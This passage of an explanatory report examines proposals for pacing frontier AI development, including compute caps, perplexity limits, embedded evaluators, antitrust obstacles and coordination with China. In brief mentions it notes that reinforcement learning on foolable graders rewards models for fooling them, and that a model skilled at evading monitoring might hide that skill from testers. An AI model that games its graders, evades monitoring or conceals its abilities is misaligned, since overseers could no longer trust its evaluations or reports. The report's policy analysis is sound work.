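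Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, proposes pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to convince China that the United States is serious, and then trying very hard to reach an international deal to slow down. If China still seemed determined to race to superintelligence, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing the race, while trying to slow China down.

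To slow AI development without stopping it, the group prefers a cap on the compute that companies use for AI research. Amodei would instead block models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Lifland thinks regulators would have to make contested judgements about whether safety and security have kept up, because the science of risk assessment is immature. He still wants the government to have the power to block models, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the public's interest against their own.

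Anthony Aguirre, who organised the 2023 pause letter, would bar anyone from building AGI until people understand how to do so safely. In *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), he calls for hard caps on the compute used to train AI, to keep systems from becoming too powerful, and on the compute used to run it, to keep them from operating too quickly. He would also make developers strictly liable for harm from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, but shield developers of more limited and controllable tools from that liability.

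| Plan | What it limits | Who checks | Who must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, September | The rate of "unchecked" progress | Evaluators inside each lab | Labs in democracies, then other governments |
| Amodei, November | Models without adequate safeguards, and the use of new models in research | Agencies, licensed testers and embedded evaluators | US lawmakers |
| Altman and Brockman | How far AI may exceed human ability | Not stated | All frontier labs |
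| AI Futures Project | AI research, first by a pause and then by a deal | The governments that make the deal | The United States, then China |
| Aguirre | Compute for training and running AI | Governments, through the chip supply chain | National governments, then others by treaty |

### Perplexity as a yardstick

Altman and Brockman need some way to measure capability, and they favour perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed eight days earlier. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. With the loss *L* in nats per token, it is

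perplexity = *e*^*L*

The Chinchilla formula gives an estimated loss of 2.00 for GPT-3 and 1.94 for Chinchilla, which correspond to perplexities of about 7.4 and 7.0. Since the loss determines the perplexity, a limit on one is a limit on both. Lower scores are better, so a lab would promise not to train a model that scored below a set floor.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a very large body of data. If that is right, perplexity measures the source of a model's abilities. A perplexity limit also has a practical advantage over a compute cap because it accounts for more efficient training methods, which let a lab build a stronger model with the same compute. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a post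 in which METR's Ajeya Cotra called perplexity a natural metric for setting limits.

OpenAI published its own results with the proposal, although this gave competitors a clearer view of its position. *OpenAI’s chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models. These figures must be losses, because perplexity can't be below 1, even for a model that is always certain and always right. If they are in nats per token, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.2. The losses are much lower than Chinchilla's partly because OpenAI measured them on computer code, which is more predictable than prose.

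Labs would promise to stay within shared limits until they understood their models' behaviour and had better tools for monitoring it. Pachocki doesn't say where the first limit should be, which would be hard to decide. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's response to OpenAI's graph, which was that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point.

### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve in return and called loss an excellent research tool, but he had three objections to using it as a limit.

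Loss does not reflect what a model gains from reinforcement learning. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese account of his article, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137, while o3 scores 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

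OpenAI's graph supports him. Mowshowitz points out that the loss barely changed in the almost three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, except in the larger GPT-4.5. A limit set just below GPT-4's loss in 2023 would have permitted most of the company's progress until late 2025. But the loss began to fall quickly again with GPT-5.3, so the same kind of limit would restrain OpenAI more today than in those years.

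His second objection is that the measure is easy to game. A lab could change its training so that the reported loss got worse while the model stayed just as capable. Ivanov's extreme example, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, is a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it gives zero probability to something that does occur, but it can be arbitrarily capable. A less obvious trick would be to move a tenth of the probability from every sensible token to nonsense tokens. That adds −ln 0.9, or about 0.105, to the loss and raises a perplexity of 7.0 to 7.8. The sensible tokens stay in the same order, and the developer can reverse the change after the test. An evaluator who could read the code would catch this, but might not be able to tell a deliberately bad training choice from an honest one.

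Kaplan's third objection is that labs under the limit would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of practice environments, and 凤凰网 reports that the company has evidence that defective ones contributed to some recent incidents. This could happen if the program that marks a model's work can be fooled, because training then rewards the model for fooling it. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that labs could also spend the waiting time finding better ways to train, and would then advance quickly once the limit rose.

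Besides loss, Kaplan wants to track a model's abilities after all its training, its skill at evading monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These are closer to the actual dangers but harder to measure, and a model that is good at evading monitoring might also hide that skill from its testers. Pachocki had asked for limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", so he and Kaplan disagree mostly about how much the other measurements should count.

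### What a cap assumes about scale

A cap on compute or perplexity restrains AI only as far as capability follows scale. If capability depended on scale alone, a compute cap would be close to perfect, because a lab that couldn't add compute couldn't add capability. Capability does roughly follow compute while methods stay the same. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) found that, at a fixed ratio of training text to parameters, a simple power law in the training budget describes the logarithm of a model's accuracy on several popular benchmarks. A regulator could use such a law to translate a budget into an approximate score, but a cap gives developers a strong reason to change their methods.

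Aschenbrenner estimates that better methods add half an order of magnitude to effective compute each year. At that rate, after two years under a fixed cap, a lab could train a model that would originally have needed ten times the permitted compute. If AI's help raised the rate to 0.85 orders of magnitude a year, this would take about 14 months. To keep the cap effective, regulators would have to lower it repeatedly or also restrict research into better methods.

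A perplexity limit deals with efficiency but does not cover training after pretraining, and Ivanov estimated how much that omission matters. He studied 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 whose parameters anyone can download. For each one, he measured the loss of the underlying pretrained model on text too recent to have been in its training data. He then fitted a formula that uses this loss and the release date to predict the finished model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year, so 52 percent of that pace would remain under a perplexity limit.

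Ivanov concludes that such a limit could at most halve the speed of progress, with a 95 percent interval of 35 to 75 percent of the original speed. The effect could be smaller because labs would move people and compute from pretraining to whatever the limit still allowed. He isn't sure that the result applies to the leading closed models. It might also understate the slowdown, because developers of open models can learn from stronger closed ones, and nobody would have a stronger model to learn from if the limit held the whole frontier back. Halving the pace would be a far bigger change than anything the labs did alone in autumn 2026.

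People who hold the broad version of the claim should expect this kind of leak, since they think reinforcement learning and other known methods supply part of what AGI needs. If the indirect version is right, regulating the use of AI in research makes more sense. A waiting period does this, and it applies to a capable model no matter how its developer made it. None of these limits would do much against the brain-like AI that Steven Byrnes expects, which someone might train on a single gaming chip without help from a frontier model.

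### Checking compliance

Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any promise about pacing, and compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. METR's work at Anthropic is an early trial of the idea. Kahn reports that Anthropic didn't let METR assess how the company divides research compute between capabilities and safety, or publish the company's own assessment of its progress on fundamental algorithms. Both kinds of information would be important in judging whether a lab was really slowing down.

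Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives some figures on how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it allocates compute. Publishing these figures helps, but outsiders still have to trust a company's numbers if the company decides which ones an evaluator may check. METR depends on Anthropic's permission because it lacks the legal authority that a bank supervisor has to demand records. Amodei's proposed law would require every frontier lab to grant access.

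Labs can't yet compare their perplexity numbers directly, although a single number may look easier to check, because perplexity depends on how a model divides text into tokens. Suppose two equally good models each have a total loss of 500 nats on the same passage. One divides the passage into 250 tokens, so its loss is 2.0 nats per token and its perplexity is 7.4. The other uses 200 longer tokens, so its loss is 2.5 nats per token and its perplexity is 12.2. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters removes this difference, and Ivanov made a similar correction for tokens.

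Evaluators would also need enough secret text that no lab had trained on. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI admits its sample was small. Toby Ord fears that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of the measurement, but Mowshowitz doubts this. Ord also objected that OpenAI used code, which recent models train on more heavily. Ivanov, however, got nearly the same results with code, web text and miscellaneous data.

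Compute is the easiest of these quantities to check from outside. Aguirre notes that only a handful of companies make specialised AI chips, so governments could verify a cap through the supply chain and require security features in the chips themselves. But compute is also the quantity that better methods make obsolete as a basis for limits, so governments face a difficult choice.

### Antitrust law

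American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce. A pact to hold back better models could look like such an agreement even if its purpose was safety. Amodei accepts that some of the most useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and says they will need government support. Encouragement from officials may not be enough, because in a 1940 case about oil companies the US Supreme Court held that officials' tacit approval of a scheme among competitors did not give the companies immunity.

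Kaplan says that under Pachocki's plan, each lab would adopt the common limits individually. That is probably legally safer than a joint contract, but a company can withdraw a promise it made on its own, as Anthropic did with its commitment to pause. If each lab promised to stop only as long as the others did, a court might still infer an agreement. A law imposing the limits would avoid both problems, since companies that obey a statute aren't colluding.

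### The lead over China

Amodei would address the fear of falling behind by slowing China's progress too. He wants to keep export controls on chips, and Mowshowitz reports that Amodei supports the Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills. Amodei also argues that the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. This is plausible if the precautions cause a delay of a few months, particularly since much of the advantage is in computing power, which a country keeps when its researchers slow down.

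Lifland considers a domestic slowdown inadequate because he thinks safety requires many years, much longer than the American lead, and only a deal with China could provide that time. The difficulty is that the pause would begin before China had agreed to anything. The first American–Soviet talks on limiting strategic weapons took two and a half years, from 1969 to 1972. Amodei puts the lead over Chinese models at no more than 6 to 12 months, so a pause that lasted through comparable talks would be more than twice as long as the lead. The United States would end the pause if China refused a deal, but American leaders might have to decide within months whether a refusal was final.

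### Open-weight models

A developer that publishes a model's parameters can't recall them. If only the large closed labs observed a limit, an open model could exceed it later, and anyone who downloaded a permitted model could train it further. Ivanov estimates that later training accounts for about half of open models' progress.

Aguirre's caps would cover these developers because they need the same kinds of chips as everyone else. His cap on the compute used to run a model would also apply to people who download one and want to run it at very large scale. Export controls limit developers in China in a similar way. But as training methods improve, matching today's leading models takes fewer chips, so these measures could more easily delay a given capability in open models than prevent it.

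One advantage of perplexity is that anyone with suitable hardware can measure it on a published pretrained model without the developer's permission. Ivanov had to leave out one model only because it didn't fit on his machine. But a test after publication comes too late to enforce a limit, so a government would need the result before the developer released the model.

### What governments have done

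On September 29 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia took part in the meeting, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Amodei says the Accord also advocated industry-wide steps similar to embedded evaluators.

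webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reports that the signers left open the possibility of later legislation. For now the Accord creates no legally binding rules, as Kanchwala, in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, makes clear. The commitments reported from it concern how companies supervise their work, and none sets a ceiling on capability or a minimum wait. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Altman sees more potential in it. He argues that the labs agreed there to establish standards and best practices, and that a discussion of perplexity could help them do so.

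Governments have done less internationally. In September, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline could help the two countries respond to a rogue agent or avoid mistaking an accident for an attack, but it doesn't slow AI development in either one. The same month, Altman told the UN Security Council that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI.

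By December 5 no common limit was in force. OpenAI and Anthropic had published their loss curves, and Kaplan had offered to work on shared measures. Mowshowitz was urging Google and the other labs to release their own figures. Amodei's principles were still an early outline for legislation. OpenAI and Anthropic both wanted limits that also applied to their rivals, but they had not settled on a measure, a first threshold or anyone with the authority to enforce it.
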